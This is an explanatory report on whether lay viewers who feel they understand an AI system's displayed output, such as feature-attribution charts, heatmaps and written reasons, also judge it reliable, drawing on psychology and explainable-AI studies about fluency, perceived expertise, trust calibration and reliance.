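# Understanding an AI Output and Believing It Reliable: How the Two Judgements Relate in Lay Viewers

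## What viewers are shown and what they judge

People who look at the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system form at least two opinions about it. One is whether they understand the output, and perhaps how the system arrived at it. The other is whether the system is reliable, meaning right often enough to depend on. Designers have long hoped that understanding would lead to confidence. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recount in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that developers of early medical programs added explanations because doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis without them. Researchers in explainable AI, who work on showing why a system produced a given output, inherited that hope. Many of them now test it on lay viewers, people with no training in machine learning.

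### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and the bank's system refuses her. A bar chart appears below the refusal. A long purple bar labelled "income" points towards refusal, and a short green one labelled "credit history" points towards approval. In this report, "the display" means everything on that screen.

She looks at the chart and thinks she understands that she was refused because her income is too low. That feeling is her perceived understanding. Her tested understanding is how well she would do on questions with right answers, and it may be much worse. For example, she may have no idea whether the system would approve a colleague with the same salary who wants a smaller loan. She may also believe that the bank's system mostly gets these cases right. That belief is perceived reliability, and it may be higher or lower than the system's actual reliability, which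 is how often it is right. Reliance is what she does next. She can't overrule the bank, but she can accept the refusal as sound, contest it, or try another lender.

Researchers more often ask participants to make the decisions themselves, as a loan officer would. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject loan requests, most of them with some form of AI help. This makes reliance easy to record, since a participant either follows the system's recommendation or doesn't. It also lets researchers control how reliable the system actually is. Cau and Spano's system was right on about 83 percent of the applications they had held back for testing, and the display included that figure. But they chose the eight requests in the main session so that the system was right on only five. A system's reliability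 depends on the cases it is given, so its accuracy on the cases a viewer sees may differ from the figure displayed.

### What is on the screen

The bars in the loan example form a feature-attribution chart, which shows how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. Two common methods of computing it are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the system on inputs similar to one case. SHAP calculates the average change in the prediction when an input is added to different combinations of the other inputs. Neither the calculation nor the chart is self-explanatory. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on explanations under European data-protection law, one participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me".

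A heatmap shows the same kind of information as colour on the input itself. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) laid a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. Yellow marked the regions that most influenced the system's finding of a defect, and blue marked those that had little influence. Such a heatmap shows an inspector where to look, but not what is wrong there. Heatmaps for text colour the words instead.

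A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the AI to give another answer. Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, give this example: "Had your income been €10,000 more, you would have been awarded the loan." Cau and Spano used a table of three altered copies of the application, with the altered values highlighted.

A confidence score is a system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right in a particular case. It is easy to confuse with stated accuracy, which describes the system's performance across many cases. A system with 83 percent accuracy can give one application a score of 20 and the next a score of 80.

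Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations, which give a rationale for the answer, from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Sun warns that explanations in general may be readable and persuasive without being faithful, meaning that they may not match how the model reached its output. This warning matters most for written reasons because their prose can be so fluent. A lay viewer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it.

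The readability of any of these displays is how easily a given viewer can get the intended information from it. Readability depends on the viewer as much as on the display, so a loan applicant may be unable to understand a chart that an analyst reads at a glance.

### Two meanings of "multi-modal"

Researchers use "multi-modal" in two different senses. In the more common one, a modality is a type of information, such as image, text, sound or table, and a multi-modal system handles more than one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, built such a system to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. For each car, they queried a language model once with the photographs, once with the technical details, and once with both. A viewer could see either the overall verdict alone or all three verdicts. The verdict based on the photographs sometimes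 differed from the one based on the details.

The other sense comes from statistics, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. A forecast is multi-modal in this sense when two or more distinct futures are each fairly likely. A plainer name is a several-outcome forecast. For example, a driving system might give a cyclist a 55 percent chance of going straight on and a 45 percent chance of turning left. Averaging the two paths would produce a diagonal that the cyclist will almost certainly not take, so an accurate display has to show both.

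A system can use several types of information and also give several outcomes, for instance when it reads camera images and map data and puts out three possible paths. Viewers have to combine the types of information into one picture, but they have to keep the outcomes separate and treat more than one as possible.

### How researchers measure the judgements

Researchers mostly measure perceived understanding and perceived reliability by having participants rate statements on a numbered scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After each display, Truss and colleagues had participants rate "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale, and then a similar statement about trust in the model's prediction. Because the first statement is about the model and the second is about a single prediction, somebody could find the model baffling and still be quite sure that a particular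 circuit board is broken. Cau and Spano used "The AI explanation provided was easy to understand", which is closer to readability than to understanding the system. Hoffman and colleagues recommend longer lists of statements, and one of their reliability items includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time".

Longer trust questionnaires can include items about understanding. A widely used one by Madsen and Gregor (2000) divides trust into five parts, including perceived understandability, so "The system performs reliably" and "It is easy to follow what the system does" both count towards trust. Correlating the total score with perceived understanding therefore partly correlates understanding with itself. The satisfaction scale that Hoffman and colleagues propose also mixes the two, because it includes an item on whether the explanation helps the viewer judge when to trust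 the tool. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, left the understandability part out of the Madsen and Gregor questionnaire, so their trust score does not include perceived understanding.

Testing viewers' understanding requires questions they can get wrong. In one common test, viewers predict the system's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which viewers predict the output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the system will do when that input is changed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants looked at line graphs with certain stretches highlighted and guessed whether the AI would label each graph Class A or Class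 B. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then judged 20 without it, where random guessing would get about ten right. In such a test, a prediction is correct if it matches the system's output, even when that output is wrong.

The other common test is a comprehension quiz. In the design that Small and colleagues proposed, participants read that the system rejected a loan request because of an income of €42,000, then mark statements as true, false, "can't say" or "don't know". One statement is that income was the strongest factor, and another is that raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision. The explanation contains nothing about repayments, so the sensible answer to the second is "can't say", which shows that the viewer noticed the omission. Participants also rate how sure they are of their answers. The earlier *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations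 in AI* (2021) paired opinion and test more closely by measuring perceived and tested versions of the same qualities, and the two did not always match.

Reliance can be measured from viewers' decisions, without a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the viewer's final choice matches the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share in which the viewer decides alone, sees the advice and then changes the decision, so every viewer must be asked twice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Mishra and colleagues include this by sorting decisions into four categories. Following correct advice and overriding wrong advice both count as appropriate reliance, following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding correct advice is under-reliance.

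### Why trust is not the same as either

Many studies measure trust instead of perceived reliability. This is often reasonable, but the two can differ. Perceived reliability is a belief about how often a system is right, while trust is an attitude that also depends on other things. The loan applicant might think the bank's system is highly accurate and still distrust it because she suspects that the bank built it to turn down people from her part of town.

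The questionnaires partly support this. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most commonly used one, from 2000, on 1,485 people. Its statements describe the system in terms ranging from dependable to deceptive, and its makers meant them to form a single scale. The answers fitted two scales better, one for trust and one for distrust. A higher total may therefore mean that viewers have become less suspicious of the system but think it no more dependable than before.

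Reliance is even further from a judgement of reliability. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, self-reported trust and the agreement rate correlated at only 0.25, and one reason they offer is that viewers often agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer. People also rely on systems out of necessity. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who called AI bad at mathematics used it anyway, and one explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A viewer who knows the subject well may also trust a system in general but overrule it in a particular case.

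### What it means for the judgements to come apart

"Understanding and trust diverge" can mean several things, and a study that can detect one may not detect another. All the figures that follow are invented.

The two judgements may be only weakly related across people. Suppose five viewers of the same display rate their understanding 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. If they rate the system's reliability 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, in the same order, the correlation is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. If they instead rate it 4, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.19, and a viewer's understanding rating barely helps predict their reliability rating.

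Suppose the five viewers with the correlation of 0.95 are given a clearer chart, which raises each one's understanding score by a point but leaves their reliability scores unchanged. The average for understanding rises from 3 to 4 and the average for reliability stays at 3, but the correlation is still 0.95, because adding the same amount to everyone's score cannot alter it. So a survey that finds a strong correlation does not establish that making a display clearer will make the system seem more reliable, which would have to be tested in an experiment.

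Experiments can produce three results of interest. In the table, the system is right in 75 percent of cases both before and after the display changes.

| Result of the new display | Perceived understanding (1–7) | Perceived reliability (1–7) | System's outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement moves, the other stays | 3.0 → 4.0 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 11 → 14 of 20 |
| The judgements move in opposite directions | 3.0 → 4.2 | 4.0 → 3.1 | 11 → 15 of 20 |
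| Both rise with nothing behind them | 3.0 → 3.9 | 4.0 → 4.8 | 11 → 11 of 20 |

The pattern in the top row can also occur in reverse, since a higher stated accuracy might raise perceived reliability without improving viewers' understanding of how the system works. This pattern is also the hardest in the table to prove, because "stays" usually means only that the researchers detected no change. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their 240 participants gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in correct decisions between the two halves of the sample, and they do not treat a smaller observed difference as evidence of no effect.

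The middle row could come about if the clearer chart let viewers see that the system was leaning on something silly.

In the bottom row, the two judgements rise together, but neither rise matches the facts. Viewers feel that they understand the system better but can predict no more than before, and they consider it more reliable although it has not improved. Researchers who used only agreement scales would record this as a success.

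### Calibrated trust

Whether a rise in trust is an improvement depends on how much viewers trusted the system before and how much trust it deserves. If they had underrated a good system, the rise in the bottom row may have made their judgement more accurate, even though they learned nothing about how the system works. Trust is calibrated when people judge a system to be as trustworthy as it is. Hoffman and colleagues similarly distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust.

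Calibration is hard to measure because nobody knows what percentage of right answers a 5 on a seven-point scale corresponds to. Researchers can instead compare systems and see whether viewers trust the better one more. Spillner and colleagues note that when there is only one system, researchers commonly use behaviour as the measure and look at which advice people follow.

Two hypothetical loan officers, Ana and Ben, each decide 100 applications with advice from a system that is right on 75 of them. Ana follows all the advice. Ben follows 60 of the 75 right recommendations and overrides 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Both make 75 correct decisions, though Ana would probably report higher trust. If the system gets worse and is right on only 50 of the next 100, and both officers keep their habits, Ana makes 50 correct decisions. Ben still follows four-fifths of the right advice and overrides three-fifths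 of the wrong advice, so he makes 40 plus 30, or 70, correct decisions.

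## Why a hard display might lower trust, or raise it

Suppose the loan applicant cannot follow the bar chart under her refusal. She will probably say that she doesn't understand the decision, but her trust in the bank's system could fall or rise. She may suspect that people who can't draw a readable chart can't build a good loan model either, or she may assume that anything so complicated must be the work of experts. Psychologists have proposed a mechanism for each reaction. Most of the supporting experiments used sentences, essays and research summaries, so they give reason to expect these reactions to AI displays but don't show that they occur.

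### Ease taken as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease or effort that comes with taking in information. A reader may find a statement easy to read only because the print is dark, without noticing that this is the reason. Because familiar and coherent statements also tend to be easy to read, she could take the ease as a sign that this one is true. A statement in faint print would not have this advantage. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, handwriting, fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the sources of ease, none of which has any bearing on whether a statement is true.

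Relying on ease is generally reasonable. A peer reviewer of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) pointed out that what is easy to process tends to be coherent and to fit what a person already knows. In the reviewer's view, people go wrong because they don't notice where the ease came from, and so treat a clear font as if it were a coherent argument.

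The standard experiment is by Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Each appeared on a white background in either a highly visible colour (red or blue) or a moderately visible one (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the moderately visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones more often than that.

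The effect was tiny, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) of 0.13. With a gap of that size, a score picked at random from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Repeating a statement raises its credibility much more, with a d of about 0.49. This comparison may understate the effect of colour, since nobody has matched colour and repetition so that they make statements feel equally easy to process.

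Even the small effect of easy reading on perceived truth is in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies of colour contrast. They also tested a refinement of the theory, which says that readers respond mostly to an unexpected switch from hard-to-read statements to an easy one. Neither the contrast nor the switch changed how true the statements seemed, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests that the colours did make reading easier. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Darker labels on an AI system's chart are therefore unlikely to make it seem much more reliable.

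Difficult wording resembles the problems people have with AI explanations more closely than pale ink does. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 71 Stanford undergraduates to read an extract from a graduate school application essay, decide whether to admit the applicant and say how confident they were. Some students read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest thesaurus entry, and a third group read a version with a third as many replacements. Oppenheimer combined each student's decision and confidence into a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). Scores averaged 0.67 for the original essays, −0.17 for the middle version and −2.1 for the most complex version.

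Replacing words with longer ones from a thesaurus can also make prose nonsensical, which might itself put readers off. So Oppenheimer tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the original. Another experiment changed only the font. Readers rated the author at 4.04 when the text was in an ornate italic font and 4.50 when it was in an ordinary one.

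Oppenheimer calls the effect "extremely robust", which seems too strong. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. The article reports a figure under 5 percent for the three versions of the essay, but its test statistic corresponds to about 9 percent. A simpler test, the correlation between complexity and acceptance, is significant. The dissertation result is almost exactly at the 5 percent threshold, and the font result is significant only if one ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. All the results point the same way, which gives the effect some support, but they come from small groups of students at one university.

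The evidence that felt effort was the cause is weaker still. In three experiments, Oppenheimer used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a second measured variable, in this case how hard readers found the text. The analysis found a reliable path from long words through difficulty to lower ratings in only the first experiment.

For the last of the five experiments, Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner and then printed some of the essays on it. The streaks made these copies hard to read, but the cause was obvious. People who read them rated the author as *more* intelligent, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they blamed the printer for the difficulty, tried to correct for it, and overcorrected. With only 27 participants, the result is suggestive at best, but it gives a reason to think that an applicant who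 blames her cracked phone screen for an unreadable chart won't hold it against the bank's system.

All of this concerns text, but *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong, 2022) applies the idea to charts.

### Obscurity taken as a sign of expertise

The best-known statement of the opposite prediction is *The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010), an essay about why readers admire intellectuals they can't follow. Too often, Sperber writes, they "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who already respects an author expects the text to be worth some effort. If she makes the effort and still doesn't understand, either the passage has little in it or it is too deep for her. Because she respects the author, she decides it is too deep, and her failure to understand becomes a reason to admire the author more. Other admirers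 reach the same conclusion, and each takes the others' admiration as further evidence, so the author's reputation can grow far beyond what anyone has understood.

Sperber argues for the guru effect but doesn't test it in an experiment. One of Oppenheimer's experiments, designed for another purpose, comes close to a test. Thirty-nine students read the same paragraph by Descartes in a simpler or a more complex translation. Half knew who the author was, and half believed that the author was anonymous. If obscurity adds to the reputation of a revered author, the complex translation should have helped Descartes. Instead, ratings of his intelligence were lower with the complex translation (5.6) than with the simpler one (6.5). Ratings of the anonymous author fell by about as much, from 4.7 to 4.0. With roughly ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest guru effect.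 Sperber's mechanism also requires readers who can't follow the text, and these students could probably follow both translations.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. One study was about food-sharing among foragers and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson had added a sentence about a mathematical model to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation had no meaning in its new setting, so nobody could have understood it. The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

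That is a small advantage (a d of about 0.2), and it depended heavily on what people had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

People who could see through the equation were not impressed by it, as one would expect if admiration depends on being unable to check. Eriksson notes that some other difference between the groups might explain the result. The medical group is too small to say much about. He also cites Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

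These results do not establish the guru effect, though, because Eriksson did not ask anyone whether the equation was hard to follow. Participants may have skipped it and noticed only that the study contained mathematics, in which case the look of rigour raised the ratings, not the difficulty. *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (The Jury Expert, 2015) describes an advertising study by Haard, Slater and Long (2004) that is open to the same doubt. Readers found claims for unproven supplements such as shark cartilage more convincing when the text included terms like "angiogenesis inhibitor". If the look of rigour is what impresses people, a designer could make an AI chart perfectly readable and it would impress them just as much.

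### Whether a trivial chart persuades

Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, argued that even a very simple chart can impress people because they associate charts with science. In their first experiment, people read about a new drug, and some also saw a bar chart that repeated two figures from the text. Of the 29 people who saw the chart, 28 said that the drug really reduced illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who read only the text.

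This result has at least two explanations. The chart may have made the claim seem more scientific, or it may have helped people see how large the drug's effect was. The original text spelled out its numbers in words, which made them harder to take in. In a second experiment, Tal and Wansink tried to rule out the second explanation by asking participants, half an hour later, by what percentage the drug had reduced illness. The chart made no clear difference to their answers. But the question only tested memory for a single round number, and with 56 students the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

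Those objections come from *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018), which repeated the chart experiments four times with 623 people in all and added a better test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all have caught a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. In the first experiment the drug had cut illness from 87 to 47 percent, so the best answer was 11.

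In that experiment, the chart helped understanding, and people who saw it made errors about a third smaller than people who didn't. But they were no more likely to say that the drug worked (87 percent, compared with 90 percent of those without the chart). The other three experiments used a smaller drop in illness and gave the comparison group the figures as numerals, and in these the benefit to understanding was small or uncertain. In the last experiment, with American participants like those in the original study, the chart reduced belief in the drug. Across all four experiments, Dragicevic and Jansen found that the chart probably improved understanding a little and very likely reduced belief a little.

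The researchers had expected the original result to hold and could not say why it didn't. One of their guesses is that the bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and made them more cautious. Whatever the reason, tested understanding and belief seem to have moved slightly in opposite directions. The experiments also imply that when a feature-attribution chart raises trust, researchers need to check whether viewers learned something from it before attributing the effect to its scientific look.

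### Feeling that one has understood

Some viewers wrongly believe they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them work, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because writing the explanations had made people notice gaps in their understanding. The overconfidence was much weaker for facts and for procedures such as following a recipe.

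Rozenblit and Keil attribute this illusion to people confusing what they can see with what they know. Someone looking at a lock can point to its parts and name them, and so feels able to explain how it works. Hardly anyone has to explain a lock, so people seldom test that feeling. The loan applicant could make the same mistake with her chart, because she can name each bar and say whether it counted for or against her. Researchers have since looked for the illusion in people who view explanations of AI.

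The illusion of explanatory depth concerns only perceived understanding. It would also raise perceived reliability if people trust whatever they think they understand, but Rozenblit and Keil did not test that assumption.

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short texts arguing for scientific claims, in versions that were easier or harder to understand. After the easy texts, readers agreed more with the claims and felt better able to judge them without an expert's help. This is the easiness effect. A reader who has followed an easy text assumes that she can also evaluate its claim, although the text may have left out complications that would worry an expert. Difficulty in following a hard text at least reminds her that she might need advice.

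This is hard to apply to AI because the system could correspond to either the text or the expert. If the display is like the text, an easy one should make the applicant more willing to accept the system's verdict and less likely to ask a financial adviser about it. If the system is like the expert, an easy display might make a loan officer more confident in her own opinion and more willing to overrule the system. Both would report high perceived understanding, but the applicant would rely on the system more and the loan officer would rely on it less.

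### What the viewer thinks difficulty means

The fluency and guru accounts could both be right about different viewers, even though they seem to contradict each other. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence.

A viewer thinks that 70 percent of AI systems are reliable. She also believes that sophisticated systems tend to have complicated displays, so that 60 percent of reliable systems have hard displays and only 40 percent of unreliable ones do. Now she meets a system with a hard display. Out of 100 systems, she would expect 70 to be reliable, and 42 of those to have hard displays. Of the 30 unreliable ones, 12 would have hard displays. So 42 of the 54 systems with hard displays are reliable:

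(0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78

Her belief that this system is reliable has risen from 70 to about 78 percent. A second viewer also starts at 70 percent, but thinks competent developers try to make their displays clear. He assumes that 40 percent of reliable systems and 60 percent of unreliable ones have hard displays, the reverse of her figures. Out of 100 systems, he therefore expects 28 reliable and 18 unreliable ones to have hard displays. Since 28 out of 46 is about 61 percent, the same chart has lowered his trust.

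Whether a hard chart raises or lowers a viewer's belief depends on whether she thinks difficulty is more common among good systems or bad ones, not on the chart itself. Oppenheimer similarly suggests that his results with essays would reverse if readers came to associate hard text with intelligent authors. If a viewer thinks difficulty is equally common in both, perhaps because she blames her phone, her belief should stay at 70 percent. Oppenheimer's readers with the faint printouts did more than discount the difficulty, which the arithmetic doesn't explain.

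If half the participants in an experiment think like the first viewer and half like the second, their average belief after a hard display is a little over 69 percent, close to the 70 percent they started with. A researcher who looked only at averages would report that difficulty has no effect on trust, even though it changed every participant's belief. A viewer can also reason perfectly and still become less accurate. If hard displays are in fact equally common among reliable and unreliable systems, the correct belief is still 70 percent, and both viewers have moved away from it.

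### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about understanding and trust together, so a study that measures only trust can seldom distinguish between them.

| Theory | If the display gets harder | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | Perceived understanding and perceived reliability both fall, unless viewers see an outside cause for the difficulty | Viewers clearly find the display harder, have nothing else to blame, and trust the system as much as before |
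| Obscurity as a sign of expertise | Perceived understanding falls and perceived reliability rises, mostly among viewers who respect the source and can't check the content | Trust rises just as much among specialists who can follow the display |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Perceived understanding falls towards tested understanding, because the display no longer seems simple; no prediction about reliability | Viewers of an easy display keep their high ratings after explaining the system, and predict its outputs well |
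| Easiness effect | Viewers become less sure of their own judgement and want an expert's opinion | Confidence and the wish for advice are the same for easy and hard displays |

To find out whether a scientific appearance persuades viewers, researchers need a different experiment, in which they add a chart or formula that teaches viewers nothing. If appearance does persuade, viewers should rate the output as more reliable, but their scores on a test of understanding should stay the same.

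The fluency prediction applies only if the easier and harder displays also contain the same information. If only the clearer chart shows the loan applicant that the system counted her postcode against her, she may trust the system less because of what she learned, even if the chart was pleasant to read.

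## How closely the two judgements go together in surveys and rating studies

Many studies have asked people how well they understand an AI output and how reliable they think it is, or something close to this. The relationships they report range from very weak to almost perfect. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and estimated the average correlation between explainability and trust at about 0.20.

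This correlation is weak, since differences in explainability would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. Suppose an experiment found the same correlation with two equal groups, one given explanations and one not. A random person from the first group would report more trust than a random person from the second about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

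### What the 90 studies have in common

A meta-analyst combines studies by converting each result to the same unit, here a correlation, and averaging the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average is hard to interpret if the studies measured different things, and "explainability" has more than one meaning. In a loan-approval experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), the researchers varied the explanations from none to interactive ones and asked participants to rate the explanations on qualities such as completeness and coherence. A meta-analyst could use either the type of explanation or the ratings to measure explainability, but neither is the same as perceived understanding, since a viewer can have a full set of explanations and still find them baffling.

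Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 107 experiments. They call the link from explanations through people's perceptions to real-world outcomes "conceptually fragmented". The measures of trust are also a problem, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies but count 30 studies as measuring trust qualitatively, which is hard to reconcile with a calculation that needs numbers.

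The results also differ by more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 percent, meaning that about 78 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which makes the standard deviation about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve around 0.196, 95 percent of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A designer therefore can't predict much about one particular display from the average. The loan-approval experiment falls well outside that range. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with interactive explanations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. This was preliminary work, though, and the effect may well shrink in a larger study.

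Some of the figures in the meta-analysis are inconsistent. The average correlation appears as both 0.196 and 0.194, the top of its 95 percent confidence interval as both 0.218 and 0.210, and the test statistic as both 17.126 and 7.68. The first two discrepancies are trivial. The third looks more serious, but 17.126 roughly fits the other numbers. If the interval extends 0.022 above an average of 0.196, the standard error is about 0.0112, and 0.196 divided by 0.0112 is 17.5. Even if 7.68 were correct, the top of the interval would be about 0.24 and the average would still be clearly above zero. Atf and Lewis also call the relationship "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, and "weak" is the better description.

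### Seven charts, with and without a written explanation

In August 2026, Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people online and showed each of them two versions of seven AI displays. One version had the chart and a short description of the scenario, and the other added an explanation by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants saw all seven plain displays first, and half saw all seven explained ones first. After each display, participants rated both their understanding and their trust from 1 to 5.

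The language model received an image of each chart and some background on the prediction task. It then wrote text that followed a fixed outline: the AI's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an analogy, and how the chart helps people in practice.

With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust rose by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. Both averages rose for all seven displays, though for one display the rise in trust could have been due to chance. An earlier run in October 2025, with 63 people and explanations by the older model GPT-4o, produced slightly larger gains of 0.43 in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

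The typical participant's ratings rose by less than these averages. The median gain was 0.143 on both questions, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by one point. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the explanations than without them, and a fifth rated their trust lower.

Differences between the displays also show how closely the two ratings moved together. The averages below combine the versions with and without the explanation.

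| What the AI predicted, and the chart | Perceived understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A person's job, from a biography (coloured words) | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Risk of death (SHAP chart for one patient) | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Credit risk (ranking of inputs) | 3.88 | 3.93 |
| Demand for rental bikes (curves) | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Risk of a heart attack (LIME bars) | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Defect in a circuit board (heatmap) | 3.63 | 3.78 |
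| Manufacturing quality (SHAP beeswarm plot) | 3.32 | 3.65 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. It is still 0.91 without the top and bottom rows, so it doesn't depend only on the extremes. A display that scored one point higher on understanding scored about 0.55 points higher on trust.

The beeswarm plot came last on both judgements. It has a row for each input, with a dot for each case in the data, so one chart can hold thousands of dots. A dot's position shows how much the input raised or lowered the prediction for that case, and its colour shows whether the input's value was high or low. A viewer has to interpret the dots' position, colour and crowding together.

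The beeswarm plot may have been less trusted because it was harder to read, as the fluency theory predicts, but the displays differed in subject as well as chart type. Someone who reads a biography can judge whether the AI's guess about the person's job makes sense, but hardly anyone can judge a prediction about manufacturing quality. Being able to check the prediction could raise ratings of both understanding and trust, whatever the chart looks like.

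### Why 0.20 and 0.98 can both be right

We can infer very little about individuals from a correlation of 0.98 between average ratings. Each average in the table comes from about 254 ratings, and averaging removes most of the differences between people, such as a general tendency to trust technology. Those differences are large, since the choice of display accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in individual trust ratings.

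The means and spreads that Truss and colleagues report are enough to calculate three correlations from the same experiment:

| What is correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Presence of the written explanation, and individual ratings of trust | about 0.14 |
| Each person's gain in understanding, and the same person's gain in trust | about 0.77 |
| Average understanding and average trust, across the seven displays | 0.98 |

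The top row is the closest to what Atf and Lewis pooled, and it is slightly below their average of 0.20, so the two studies agree. Whether a person saw an explanation did little to predict how much they would trust a prediction, because people differed so much to begin with. But the people who felt they understood more with the explanations were mostly the ones who trusted more.

### Whether understanding produced the trust

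Truss and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in trust passed through perceived understanding. For each participant, they averaged the ratings for the seven plain displays and for the seven explained ones, and took the difference. The average change was 0.351 in understanding and 0.255 in trust. Across participants, each extra one-point rise in understanding tended to come with an extra 0.682-point rise in trust.

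Multiplying the average gain in understanding by this slope gives the indirect effect, the part of the gain in trust that goes along with understanding:

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

The remaining 0.016 (0.255 − 0.239) is the direct effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To gauge the uncertainty in the indirect effect, the researchers redrew the sample of participants at random 10,000 times and recalculated the effect each time. It was between 0.115 and 0.380 in the middle 95 percent of these samples.

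Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a cause, although the explanations appeared to raise trust almost entirely by making people feel that they understood. The experiment controlled only whether an explanation was present, and the slope of 0.682 comes from uncontrolled differences between people.

The same calculation can be reversed, so that trust accounts for understanding. Going by the reported spreads, a participant whose trust rose by one extra point gained about 0.88 extra points of understanding. Multiplying this by the average gain in trust gives 0.22 points, so nearly two-thirds of the gain in understanding "passes through" trust. This could happen, since a person who has decided that a system is sound may feel less need to question whether she follows it. The reversed calculation leaves more unexplained than the original does, but this difference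 doesn't settle the direction, because a single answer on a five-point scale is too crude a measure of each judgement.

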